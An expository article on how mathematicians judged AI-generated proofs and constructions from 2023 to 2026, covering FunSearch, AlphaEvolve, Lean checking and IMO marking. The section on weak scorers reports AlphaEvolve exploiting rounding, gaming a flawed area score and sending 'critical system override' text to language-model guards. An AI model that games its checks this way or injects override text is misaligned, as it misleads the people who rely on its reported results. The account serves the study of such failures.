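# How mathematicians evaluated AI-generated proofs and constructions, 2023 to 2026

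## What a mathematician checks in a machine's result

Mathematicians accept a new result once other mathematicians have checked its proof. Until recently, the author and the checker were both people, usually with similar training, but between 2023 and 2026 that stopped being a safe assumption. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, most of them using large language models, first found explicit examples that beat known records, and then proved conjectures that had been open for decades. By the autumn of 2026 they were producing hundreds of proofs. People still had to decide which of these to believe, and they relied on habits they had developed for checking one another's work.

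### What counts as a proof

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates the exact definition of proof that the German mathematician David Hilbert gave about a century ago. A proof is a list of formal statements ending with the theorem. Each statement A is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, "B" and "B implies A". Almost nobody uses this definition, and Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, knows of no mathematician who ever tried to submit a paper written this way.

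The proofs mathematicians submit are closer to directions for writing a formal proof. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, traces the usual account to Saunders Mac Lane, who described a working proof as a sketch with enough detail to make its translation into a formal proof routine. Bourbaki, the pen name of a group of mostly French mathematicians, thought the translation would require only patience, though a great deal of it. Gaps are therefore normal. *A New Style of Proof for Mathematics Organized as a Network* (2018) describes an ordinary published proof as one that may have ambiguous notation and unstated assumptions, which the reader is expected to work out. An essay from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) goes further and treats it as the main property of a proof that a suitably qualified reader can fill the gaps and check any doubtful step.

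A proof that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 for every whole number n shows why the reader has to be qualified. The expression equals (n − 1)n(n + 1), the product of three consecutive whole numbers. At least one of them is even and one is a multiple of 3, so the product is a multiple of 6. The last step omits the reason that a number divisible by both 2 and 3 must be divisible by 6, which is that 2 and 3 have no common factor. Anyone who has taken a first course in number theory supplies that reason without noticing.

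Now take the claim that the product of four consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 8. Someone might argue that one of the four is a multiple of 4 and at least one is even, so 4 and 2 both divide the product, and therefore 8 does. The leap looks the same as before, but here it is a mistake, since 4 and 2 both divide 12 and 8 does not. The claim is true, because two of the four numbers are even and one of those two is a multiple of 4, but the argument as written does not prove it.

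Philosophers disagree about how much the formal ideal explains. Jeremy Avigad, who defends the usual account, holds that judging a proof correct is in effect judging that a formal version exists, and that a reader's instincts are reliable to the extent that they track this. Hamami points out that, under this account, any proof that mathematicians accept as rigorous in practice must be translatable into a formal one. This could be false. Mathematicians also developed their sense of which steps are routine from other mathematicians' papers, so it may be less reliable for an argument that no person would have written.

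### The questions a judge asks

"Is it right?" runs together several questions that can have different answers:

1. Is each step valid?
2. Is anything missing that a competent reader could not supply?
3. Does the argument answer the question that was posed?
4. Is the result new?
5. Does it matter?

The steps in the proof about n³ − n are valid, a competent reader can fill the one gap, and the argument answers the question posed, but the result is neither new nor important. A flawless proof that n³ − n is always a multiple of 3 would not answer that question, which was whether it is always a multiple of 6.

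Mathematicians often check a machine's proof line by line, because it is useful to know where the proof fails. Ernest Ryu, a mathematician then at the University of California, Los Angeles, worked with ChatGPT in October 2025 on an optimization problem that had been open since 1983. He told Quanta Magazine, for its article *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, that the model kept giving him incorrect proofs, but that the steps before the error were often correct and sometimes helpful. He kept those steps, which he would have lost by rejecting each proof outright, then threw out the rest and prompted again. A simplified version of the problem took about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result took a few more days.

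The fifth question is the easiest to leave out when the author is a machine. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue that being formalizable is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to give mathematicians what they want from it, and that a supply of correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics. They draw on Yehuda Rav's 1999 thought experiment about an oracle that rules on the truth of any mathematical statement. Rav thought such an oracle would end the subject, because mathematicians invent their concepts and methods while looking for proofs. Even a reader who finds this overstated can accept a narrower point that Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, made at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Somebody has to check proofs, explain them and fit them into wider theories,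 and the community has to choose which results deserve that effort, according to The Decoder's report on the talk, *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

### Constructions, prose proofs and formal proofs

How much of this a computer can take over depends on what the machine hands in.

A construction is an explicit mathematical object whose properties prove a claim. A construction that disproves a conjecture is called a counterexample. Around 2024, researchers gave AI the problem of placing as many points as possible on a grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. A short program can check a proposed set of 100 points by comparing the distances within all 161,700 triples. If no triple is isosceles, at least 100 points fit, and no one needs to know how the machine found them. The program doesn't show whether 101 points would fit or whether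 someone had already published the same arrangement. When a construction is an infinite family, someone must prove that every member has the required properties. This was the case for the counterexample to the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, which had to include ever larger sets of points.

A prose proof is written in ordinary mathematical language, like most proofs in journals. No program settles any of the five questions for it. When OpenAI released its attempts at a set of research problems in February 2026, *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. A language model can act as an automated grader, and its opinion is often good. But Nie, Ye and colleagues, who build such graders, start from the position that a model's verdict cannot reliably establish that a result is valid (*One-Sided Verification Under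 Limited Expert Review*, 2026).

A formal proof is written in a computer language that lets a program check every step. Most formal proofs from this period are in Lean, a proof-checking language with a large shared library of mathematics called Mathlib. Lean is a big piece of software, but its users do not have to trust all of it. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that every proof, however the author produced it, has to pass through a small trusted component called the kernel. The kernel checks each inference against fixed logical rules. It does not fill in missing steps, so it rejects a proof with a gap even if a competent reader could easily fill it.

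A kernel can have bugs. Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls that for years people found very few that mattered, and that in 2026 AI models became good at finding them. Some users then wondered whether an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of producing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do so unless someone asked it to. The standard precaution is to export the proof and run it through several checkers written by different programmers, in the hope that they do not share a mistake. One public collection now has 36 checkers, including Breitner's con-leche, which comes with a formal proof about itself.

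The fullest example of the routine so far is the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released in November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks: experts had vetted the formal statement, dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output, two comparison tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly the vetted statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Computers did nearly all of this, but people have to do the first check, because no kernel can determine whether a formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the original question (its statement fidelity). Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, made the same reservation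 on the day of the announcement.

Companies often publish a formal proof and a prose version side by side, and readers can mistake a check of the first for a check of the second. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) separates two claims: that some formal proof of the theorem exists, and that one exists that corresponds to the particular prose argument. Only the first is straightforward to establish. A Lean file can show that a theorem is true even if the write-up contains a bad step, so anyone who wants to learn from the write-up still has to read it critically.

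Automatic checking also changes how developers can train the machines. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For a prover, a model that writes proofs, the task can be to prove a formal statement, with a score of 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it does not, so no person has to write or mark a solution. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares attempts at the same problem. If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, so before any rescaling each success has a weight of 0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25 in the adjustment. If all eight fail, their scores are equal and the comparison gives no signal, which is why developers look for problems near the limit of what the model can do. With prose proofs, a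 developer has to reward something weaker, such as an automated grader's approval, and the model may then get better at getting proofs approved without getting better at mathematics.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A judge commits a false acceptance by passing a proof that is wrong or incomplete, and a false rejection by failing or marking down one that is correct and complete. The divisibility arguments above can lead to both errors. A hurried judge who already knows that the product of four consecutive numbers is a multiple of 8 passes the faulty argument because its conclusion is true and its pattern is familiar. A severe judge fails the sound argument because it goes from "2 and 3 divide it" to "6 divides it" without stating a reason. Both judges need to know why 2 and 3 behave differently from 2 and 4, since making the first stricter and the second more lenient would only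 swap their errors.

Nie and colleagues build that distinction into their grader. One part of the system proposes possible errors, and another sorts each of them into unreal, minor or substantial; only a substantial error sinks the proof. They also work out what the two kinds of mistake cost when a program screens proofs before experts read them. Let p be the share of proofs that are correct, a the program's false acceptance rate and r its false rejection rate. For every correct proof that gets through, experts read on average

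1 + (1 − p)a / (p(1 − r))

proofs. If one proof in a hundred is correct, and the program wrongly rejects 5% of the correct ones and wrongly accepts 30% of the others, that comes to about 32 readings for each correct proof. Cutting the false acceptances to 10% brings it down to about 11. Overall accuracy would be a poor guide here, because a program that rejected everything would be right 99 times in 100 and would lose every discovery.

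Real screens still let through many invalid proofs. Nie and colleagues used fairly weak models to imitate problems beyond a grader's own ability. On research-level problems, with false rejections held to 5%, repeated voting by one such model caught 36% of the invalid proofs. Their best version, after GRPO training of the part that judges errors, caught 62%, so more than a third of the invalid proofs would still have reached an expert.

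### From program search to mass releases

The main events fall in this order.

- December 2023: Google DeepMind published FunSearch, an early success for program search, in which a language model writes and rewrites programs and an automatic scorer keeps those whose output is best.
- July 2024: two DeepMind systems, one of them writing its proofs in Lean, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the annual contest for school students.
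- May 2025: by the end of the month four researchers had tried AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind program search, on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine gives the tally as 23 small improvements on the best known result and 36 ties.
- July 2025: several AI models solved five of the six IMO problems.
- October 2025: OpenAI researchers promoted breakthroughs by the company's GPT-5 model and met a backlash, which eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recalls. The dispute was over whether the results were new.
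- February 2026: the First Proof challenge set ten research-level questions, and AI models answered more than half.
- 20 May 2026: OpenAI announced a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a 1946 problem of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes a shock to the whole field.
- August 2026: OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, each with a Lean proof.
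- 8 September 2026: OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) settled whether the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, again with both a write-up and a Lean proof.
- 6 October 2026: the company released 722 papers in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems tried, by the count in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Many but not all of the proofs had Lean versions, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and an average result had used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.
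- 20 November 2026: Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day.

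## Checking constructions found by program search

A program search can't start without a program that scores candidates, and anyone can run that same program on whatever the search finds. This makes constructions the easiest machine results to judge, although the hard part is writing a scorer that measures the right thing.

### How FunSearch works

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that pairs a language model with a scorer. The user writes the scorer, a short program that takes a candidate solution and returns a number. The user usually also writes a skeleton, a program that is complete except for one function. In the mathematical problems, the skeleton builds a set of points one at a time, always adding the point with the highest priority among those that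 keep the set valid. The missing function assigns the priorities. At first it gives every point the same priority, and the language model's only task is to improve this function.

1. FunSearch picks two earlier versions of the function from its database, favouring high scores and short code. It pastes them into a prompt, the worse one first, as priority_v0 and priority_v1, and adds the opening line of an empty function, priority_v2.
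2. The language model writes the body of priority_v2. The team used Codey, an existing model for writing code, and did not train it further on these problems.
3. FunSearch runs the completed program and scores the set it builds. It discards any program that runs too long, uses too much memory or returns something invalid.
4. The remaining programs join the database, and the loop starts again.

FunSearch's published results took on the order of a million samples from the model. FunSearch keeps its programs in separate groups so that one mediocre idea cannot take over the database. Every four hours it clears out the weaker half of the groups and restarts each from the best program of a surviving group. The search ends with a program that prints the construction when run. False output from the model does little harm because bad ideas get low scores and are dropped.

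### A cap set, checked by hand

The best-known FunSearch result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line. Each point has n coordinates, each of them 0, 1 or 2, and arithmetic is modulo 3, so 3 counts as 0 and 4 counts as 1. A line consists of three points a, a + d and a + 2d, where d is not zero. Their sum is 3a + 3d, which is zero, and any three different points that sum to zero form a line. A proposed cap set can therefore be checked by adding up every three different points in it and confirming that no sum is zero.

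In two dimensions, the points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) contain four triples:

- (0,0) + (0,1) + (1,0) = (1,1)
- (0,0) + (0,1) + (1,1) = (1,2)
- (0,0) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,1)
- (0,1) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,2)

No three of the four points sum to (0,0) modulo 3, so they form a cap set. With (2,2) added, they would no longer form one, because (0,0) + (1,1) + (2,2) = (3,3), which equals (0,0) modulo 3.

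Ruling out a cap set of five points takes a separate argument. If there were one, three parallel lines would cover all nine points of the plane, and each would contain at most two of the five, so one line would contain exactly one, say P. Four lines pass through P. The line already chosen contains none of the other four points, so those four lie on the remaining three lines. Two of them must therefore lie on the same line through P, which gives three points on a line, and a cap set doesn't allow that.

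The eight-dimensional space has 6,561 points. The largest known cap set there had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512. A computer could check the new set by adding up all 22,238,720 triples, but checking pairs is faster. For any two points a and b, only the point −a − b completes the line, so the computer looks up whether that point is in the set. The 512 points form 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs, which an ordinary laptop can check in well under a second.

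Finding the set was much harder than checking it. Only four of 140 runs reached size 512, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimated that a brute-force search would face around 3 to the power 1,600 possibilities. Nobody knows whether 513 is possible, since mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to dimension 6.

### AlphaEvolve and its records

AlphaEvolve, introduced in May 2025 (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*), follows the same plan with stronger models. It rewrites whole files of up to hundreds of lines instead of one short function, and it needs thousands of samples instead of millions. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time.

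*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gave a full account of the 67-problem trial, including the eight problems on which, by Quanta Magazine's tally, AlphaEvolve fell short of the best known result. For most of the record attempts, the team used "search mode", in which AlphaEvolve evolves programs that look for a construction. Each program gets a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to a language model can then start a search through millions of candidates.

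The table gives some of the main records as they stood at the end of 2025. Some have probably fallen since.

| Problem | Earlier record | Program search | Later human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap set in dimension 8 (larger is better) | 496 | 512 (FunSearch) | none listed |
| Equal spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions (larger) | 592 | 593 | none listed |
| Points on a 64 × 64 grid with no isosceles triangle (larger) | 110 | 112 | none listed |
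| Exponent for how far differences can outnumber sums in sets of whole numbers (larger) | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 1.173077 |
| Constant for small sets whose differences cover 1 to n (smaller) | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | none listed |
| Constant in Erdős's minimum overlap problem (smaller) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | none listed |

People beat the fourth record within months, using methods closer to those behind the older human constructions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same type that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

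Several of the 67 problems came from Erdős, and apart from the tiny gain on minimum overlap, the results were mostly ties or failures. One problem is whether every network in which each node has at least three neighbours contains a loop whose length is a power of 2. AlphaEvolve searched networks of up to 40 nodes and found no counterexample. Another concerns sets of whole numbers in which the product of any two members, plus one, is divisible by a square larger than 1. AlphaEvolve found only the construction Erdős had conjectured to be best. Shortly before the paper was finished, other mathematicians proved that this construction is optimal for all large enough cases. A third problem is to find a long sequence of plus and minus signs that stays nearly balanced along every evenly spaced selection. AlphaEvolve reached length 200 unaided and 380 with a hint, while the maximum is 1,160.

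### How searches exploited weak scorers

Terence Tao, one of the four researchers, wrote in his blog post on the project, *math discovery at scale* (2025), that AlphaEvolve was extremely good at finding exploits in the scoring code. It found one while working on another Erdős problem, which asks whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at equal distance from it. Computers usually round real numbers, so the scorer accepted distances that agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve exploited this by putting many of the points in almost the same place.

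Squeezing the points together worked because it made their distances to another vertex nearly equal. If four points lie in a row, a small distance s apart, and another vertex faces the row side-on from a distance of 1, their distances to that vertex differ by only about s². When s is 0.00001, the distances agree to within about one part in ten billion, but the polygon is no closer to being a real counterexample. The scorer that Georgiev and colleagues describe divides the error by the square of the shortest side. In this example, it divides roughly s² by s², which gives about 1 however small s is, so squeezing the points together no longer helps. With that scorer, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others equidistant from it, which mathematicians already had, but none with four.

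Exact arithmetic is a more thorough remedy. If the coordinates are whole numbers or fractions, a program can compare squared distances without rounding. However, some arrangements of points and lines exist only with irrational coordinates, and a search restricted to fractions will never find them. Interval arithmetic is a compromise in which the program stores a lower and an upper limit for every quantity and accepts a condition only if it holds in the worst case. This works well for inequalities that hold by some margin, but it cannot by itself show that two quantities are exactly equal.

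AlphaEvolve reduced the total overlap between the 593 spheres to less than about 10⁻²⁰, but not to zero. Georgiev and colleagues say that simple mathematical results can turn such an approximate solution into an exact one. One way is to scale up the spheres' centres and round their coordinates to whole numbers. Two outer spheres do not overlap if their directions from the middle are at least 60 degrees apart. They are at least that far apart whenever the distance between the two rounded points is at least as large as the distance of either from the middle, because the angle opposite the longest side of a triangle is at least 60 degrees. The squared distances are all whole numbers, so a computer can compare them exactly for all 175,528 pairs.

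In another case, the scorer measured the wrong thing, which exact arithmetic would not have fixed. The team wanted AlphaEvolve to find the smallest possible share of triangles in a network for each share of edges. Each network it proposed gave a point on a chart, with the share of edges on the horizontal axis and the share of triangles on the vertical axis. The scorer joined the points with straight lines and gave better scores for a smaller area underneath. The true curve bulges upwards in places, and AlphaEvolve soon scored better than the true optimum by placing its points so that the straight lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

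The new scorer relied on the fact that as the share of edges grows, the minimum share of triangles never falls, and it rises at most three times as fast. The scorer drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right, neither of which can fall below the true curve. The search then converged on the right answer. The team could spot the flaw because Razborov had already proved the optimum, but on an open problem the flawed score might have been mistaken for a new record.

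A strict scorer can also underestimate a result. The moving sofa problem is to find the largest shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve described the motion as a series of separate positions, and a scorer that checked only those positions would accept a shape that passed through a wall between them. The team's scorer therefore counted only the parts of the shape that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. For a three-dimensional version of the problem, this gave a volume of at least 1.81, compared with an estimated 1.77 for the best earlier candidate. The team believes the shape's true volume is about 1.84.

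The weakest scorer was a language model. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to question three guards in a logic puzzle, with cheap language models playing the guards. It found a perfect strategy that should have earned $110 every time, but the models misunderstood its convoluted questions, and it averaged $83. After more attempts, AlphaEvolve wrote a message that announced a "critical system override" and ordered the guard to tell the truth. This message earned the full $110 but did not improve on the earlier solution to the puzzle.

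It is hard to give a single figure for the human work. Georgiev and colleagues needed up to a few hours on average to set up a problem, and the language model calls for one easy inequality cost a few dollars. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that subject experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would steer AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Practice may explain part of the difference, since Georgiev's team says it got better at prompting over time. The team also says AlphaEvolve always did much better with an expert in the problem. AlphaEvolve found the arrangement of 112 points on the grid after the team suggested that the best arrangement was probably nearly symmetric, with most points near the edge. It found the improved difference sets only after someone supplied code for a classical construction.

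### What mathematicians gained, and what was missing

Jordan Ellenberg, a University of Wisconsin–Madison mathematician who co-wrote the FunSearch paper, has been involved in two cases where people learned something from reading the program that they would probably have missed in a list of points.

One of FunSearch's results concerned the growth rate of cap sets. If the largest cap set in dimension n has c points, the nth root of c measures how fast the sizes grow, and the upper limit of this number over all n is called the cap set capacity. FunSearch first raised the best lower bound on the capacity from 2.2180 to 2.2184, using an object in 12 dimensions that specifies how to combine small cap sets into large ones. The researchers then read the program that generated it and noticed that it treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three. They confirmed that rotating the coordinates within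 any group left the object unchanged. They then restricted FunSearch to objects with this kind of symmetry, which shrank the search enough to reach 24 dimensions and a bound of 2.2202. The new object has 237,984 vectors, but a few lines of code generate it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues point out that 2.2202 is still far from the upper bound of 2.756.

The other case began in October 2025, when Ellenberg asked for an AlphaEvolve run on permutations, the ways of ordering a deck of cards. He and four colleagues wanted examples that maximized a measure of complexity. The winning program had about 50 lines. Ellenberg realized that it shrank to about five when the number of cards was a power of 2, and the group could then analyse it by hand. They found large hypercubes, or cubes of many dimensions, inside a structure that mathematicians had studied for decades. Ellenberg told Quanta Magazine that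 they had asked for something else and had not expected a hypercube.

Mathematicians are less likely to learn why a result is true from a construction found in search mode. A program that searches for a good object need not contain a simple description of it, and some record-setting objects may not have one. AlphaEvolve's best function for one inequality is a step function with 50,000 steps, so irregular that the team found it hard to plot. The function proves the bound, but nobody has learned from it why the bound should be true.

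Program search also does not prove that a construction is optimal. Tao explained that, outside a few special situations, AlphaEvolve gives bounds from one side only, so a failed search for a counterexample does not prove a conjecture. For example, the last problem of the 2025 IMO asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. An easy arrangement uses 4,048 tiles, and AlphaEvolve found the best one, which uses 2,112. It could not prove that 2,111 tiles are too few, which was the harder part of the problem.

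AlphaEvolve also produced infinite families, which need a proof just as the unit distance counterexample did. A Kakeya set is a set of points that contains a line in every direction, and mathematicians look for small ones. AlphaEvolve found a three-dimensional construction in arithmetic modulo p, for every prime p that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. Deep Think, another Google system, derived an exact formula for its size, p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8. For p = 5 the formula gives 53 of the 125 points, which matches a direct count. Agreement at several primes made the team fairly confident, but only a proof could settle every case, and a third system, AlphaProof, produced one in Lean. In four dimensions the team had no exact formula to compare with a count, and the argument was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check the prose proof themselves.

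### Whether strange constructions met resistance

A construction's odd appearance should not matter once a computer has checked it, and it seems not to have affected judgments of correctness. When AlphaEvolve used a very irregular function to set a record on an inequality, the researcher Damek Davis tried to beat the record with a range of other optimization methods and could not.

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) questioned the importance of the constructions but not their correctness. For spheres in 11 dimensions, the proven upper limit is 868, so going from 592 to 593 closes about 0.36% of the gap. The earlier figure of 592 came from a general study of symmetry, which Davis thought was more interesting and more likely to lead to further results. He noted that he is not a mathematician and had not yet heard from experts.

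Davis made a similar point about AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or square tables of numbers, with 48 multiplications instead of 49. The method uses complex numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes three multiplications of real numbers. For matrices of real numbers, the method therefore takes between 50 and 144 multiplications. It is correct, but it does not save work in the case most readers would have in mind. Davis also asked DeepMind to publish the problems on which AlphaEvolve had found nothing new, and the November paper largely did so.

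Nobody seems to have compared how mathematicians receive an odd-looking construction and a tidy one of equal strength, and most of the published reactions come from people who worked on the tools. These people were sometimes critical of their own results, however. In one problem, AlphaEvolve searched for sets of numbers, in arithmetic modulo a prime, that have few different sums and few different products. For primes around a billion, it found sets of roughly 31,600 numbers that did slightly better than the standard construction. The sets passed every check, but Georgiev and colleagues traced the advantage to the small size of the examples, concluded that it would become negligible for larger primes, and warned readers not to treat it as evidence of the long-run behaviour.

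## How AI solutions were marked at the International Mathematical Olympiad

AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 2,112 tiles would not have earned full marks at the IMO, because contestants also have to prove that no smaller number works. They write these proofs in prose, which people have to read and mark. The IMO has organized this marking since 1959, so its scores were the obvious choice for AI companies that wanted to show their systems could write proofs.

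### How a script gets its score

Contestants sit two papers of four and a half hours each, with three problems per paper. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42. In 2026 there were 666 contestants, so the markers had a few days to grade almost 4,000 scripts.

The official markers have the title of coordinator. Evan Chen, who was one in 2024 and 2025, describes the job in vEnhance's *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025), a post on his blog under his online name. It goes roughly like this:

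1. Before the exam, the coordinators for each problem write a marking scheme, which lists the steps towards a solution that earn points. They have not seen any students' work.
2. After the exam, the coordinators read the scripts. The leader of each national team reads that team's scripts separately.
3. The leader and the coordinators meet and agree a score for each script. The leader makes the best honest case for the students and translates where necessary, while the coordinators try to hold every country to the same standard.
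4. If a leader objects, the coordinators can call over the captain for that problem. The last resort is a meeting of the jury, on which all the leaders sit.

People at the IMO joke that the leaders are defence lawyers and the coordinators are prosecutors, although Evan Chen finds the process much friendlier than that. It gives every student an advocate. If a correct argument looks odd, the student's leader has a strong reason to work out why it is correct and explain it to the markers before they settle on a low score.

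### A marking scheme for a snail

Coordinators have to decide how many marks a partial solution is worth before they know what students will try. This can take a lot of mathematics, as it did for Chen's problem in 2024.

Turbo the snail must get from the top row to the bottom row of a grid with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the top and bottom ones hides one monster, and no two monsters share a column. Turbo moves one square at a time, horizontally or vertically. When he meets a monster, he remembers its position and starts a new attempt from the top row. The problem is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees he can reach the bottom row.

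Two attempts are not enough. The first square he enters in row 2 may hold a monster. On his second attempt he must enter row 3 from another square of row 2, so he arrives in a different column from that monster, and the square he enters may hold the monster of row 3.

Three attempts are enough. Turbo spends his first walking along row 2 until he finds its monster. The squares below it are safe because no column has two monsters. If the monster is not at either end of the row, he has two ways to reach those squares. He can pass the monster on its left, go down one square, step right into the safe column and head straight down, or he can take the mirror image of that route on the right. Each route has only one square that might be dangerous, and both of those squares are in row 3, which has one monster, so at least one route works.

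If the monster is at the end of row 2, say on the far left, Turbo can pass it on only one side. On his second attempt, he follows a staircase from column 2, moving alternately right and down. If he meets no monster, he reaches the bottom. If he meets one, he follows the staircase again on his third attempt but enters that monster's row to the left of it. He then walks left to the first column, since the row has no other monsters. The only monster in that column is in row 2, above him, so he can go straight down.

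The marking scheme had items labelled A to K, but only G and H mattered for almost all scripts. Item G gave 1 point for the idea in the easier case, where Turbo can pass a monster on both sides. Item H gave 1 point for the idea in the harder case, which was to find two monsters so that Turbo can cut in behind the upper one. Most scripts scored 0, 1 (for item G) or 7.

The coordinators wrote these items only after solving the problem themselves and classifying every strategy that always succeeds in three attempts. All such strategies were fairly similar. Evan Chen calls this classification essential, because markers usually have to write a scheme without knowing whether some student will find a completely different solution. For this problem, the classification ruled that out, which gave strong protection against marking down a correct answer for being unusual. Most problems don't allow such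 a classification.

Drafting the scheme still took most of a day, and Chen then read scripts from about three in the afternoon until one in the morning. He spent several of his meetings with leaders explaining what G and H meant, using an appendix of diagrams.

### One wrong value

Problem 3 at the 2025 Olympiad concerned functions f on the positive whole numbers for which f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a) for all a and b. Contestants had to find the smallest number c such that f(n) is at most cn for every such function and every n.

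The answer is 4. To show that no smaller value works, a student needs an example where f(n) = 4n for some n. A natural attempt sets f(n) to 1 when n is odd and to four times the largest power of 2 dividing n when n is even. This gives f(4) = 16, as needed, but it also gives f(2) = 8. With a = b = 2, the rule then requires 8 to divide 2² − 8⁸, but it doesn't, because 8 divides 8⁸ but not 4. Changing only f(2), from 8 to 2, repairs the example.

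A student who makes this mistake has the right answer and an example that fails at one value out of infinitely many. Evan Chen lists it among the cases he wishes the marking scheme had covered, along with students who gave too small a value for c because of a fixable slip in counting powers of 2. The coordinators had instead spent a lot of time arguing about a deduction that, as far as he knows, no student made. The scheme was also harsh, and several times he had to call over the problem captain to assure a leader that it really was that strict.

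A completely correct proof gets 7 points under any reasonable marking scheme. If a proof is incomplete, a marker without the official scheme can only guess how many points the official markers would deduct. AI companies argued about this in 2025.

### 2024: four sevens and two zeros

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two systems that attempted that year's six problems. AlphaProof handled algebra and number theory, AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry, and together they solved four.

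AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean. To train it, DeepMind used a version of its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into formal statements. AlphaProof then searched for proofs or disproofs of these statements, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for those that Lean accepted. Training continued during the contest, when AlphaProof generated variations of the contest problems and practised on them until it could solve the originals.

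AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with a program that works out the consequences of geometric facts. The language model suggests extra points or lines to add to the diagram. In Problem 4, it added a point E that made a right angle with two existing points, which produced several of the similar triangles needed for the proof. The system solved the problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language.

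People translated the problems into formal mathematical language by hand, whereas students read them in ordinary language. Students had four and a half hours for each paper, while one AI solution took minutes and others took up to three days. These differences make the AI's score harder to compare with a student's, but they do not affect whether the proofs are correct.

The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions under the IMO's rules for awarding points. Gowers is a Fields medallist who won an IMO gold medal. Myers won two IMO gold medals and chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems. They gave each of the four solutions 7 points, for a total of 28, when a gold medal required at least 29.

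A Lean proof leaves little room for a score between 0 and 7. If the proof compiles and the formal statement matches the problem, no step is missing and the proof deserves full marks. If it does not compile, the file might still contain a result that would earn a student a point or two, but someone would have to read it and compare it with the marking scheme. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored nothing on the two problems they didn't solve. On one of these, the snail problem, item G of the marking scheme gave a point for noticing that Turbo the snail can pass a monster on both sides. With that extra point, a student who otherwise had the same 28 points as the AI systems would have won a gold medal.

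### What the compiler leaves to the marker

Many IMO problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, and a proof can compile without giving a useful answer. Problem 1 in 2024 asked for all real numbers α such that, for every positive whole number n, the sum

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n. Here ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. The answer is the even whole numbers. For α = 2, for example, the sum is n(n + 1), which is always a multiple of n. For α = 1 and n = 2 it is 3, which is not a multiple of 2.

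A formal version of a problem might say that the set of all α with the required property equals A, and leave the system to fill in A. The system could then fill in "the set of all α with the required property", and Lean would accept a one-line proof that this set equals itself. The statement is true, but a student who wrote it would get no points. So either a marker has to check that the answer is explicit, or someone has to supply the answer before the prover starts. DeepMind used separate informal systems to find final answers, and AlphaProof had to prove that an answer was correct.

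Problem 6 was the hardest on the paper, and only five contestants solved it. It concerns functions f from the rational numbers (whole numbers and fractions) to themselves. For every x and y, at least one of these must hold:

- f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y
- f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)

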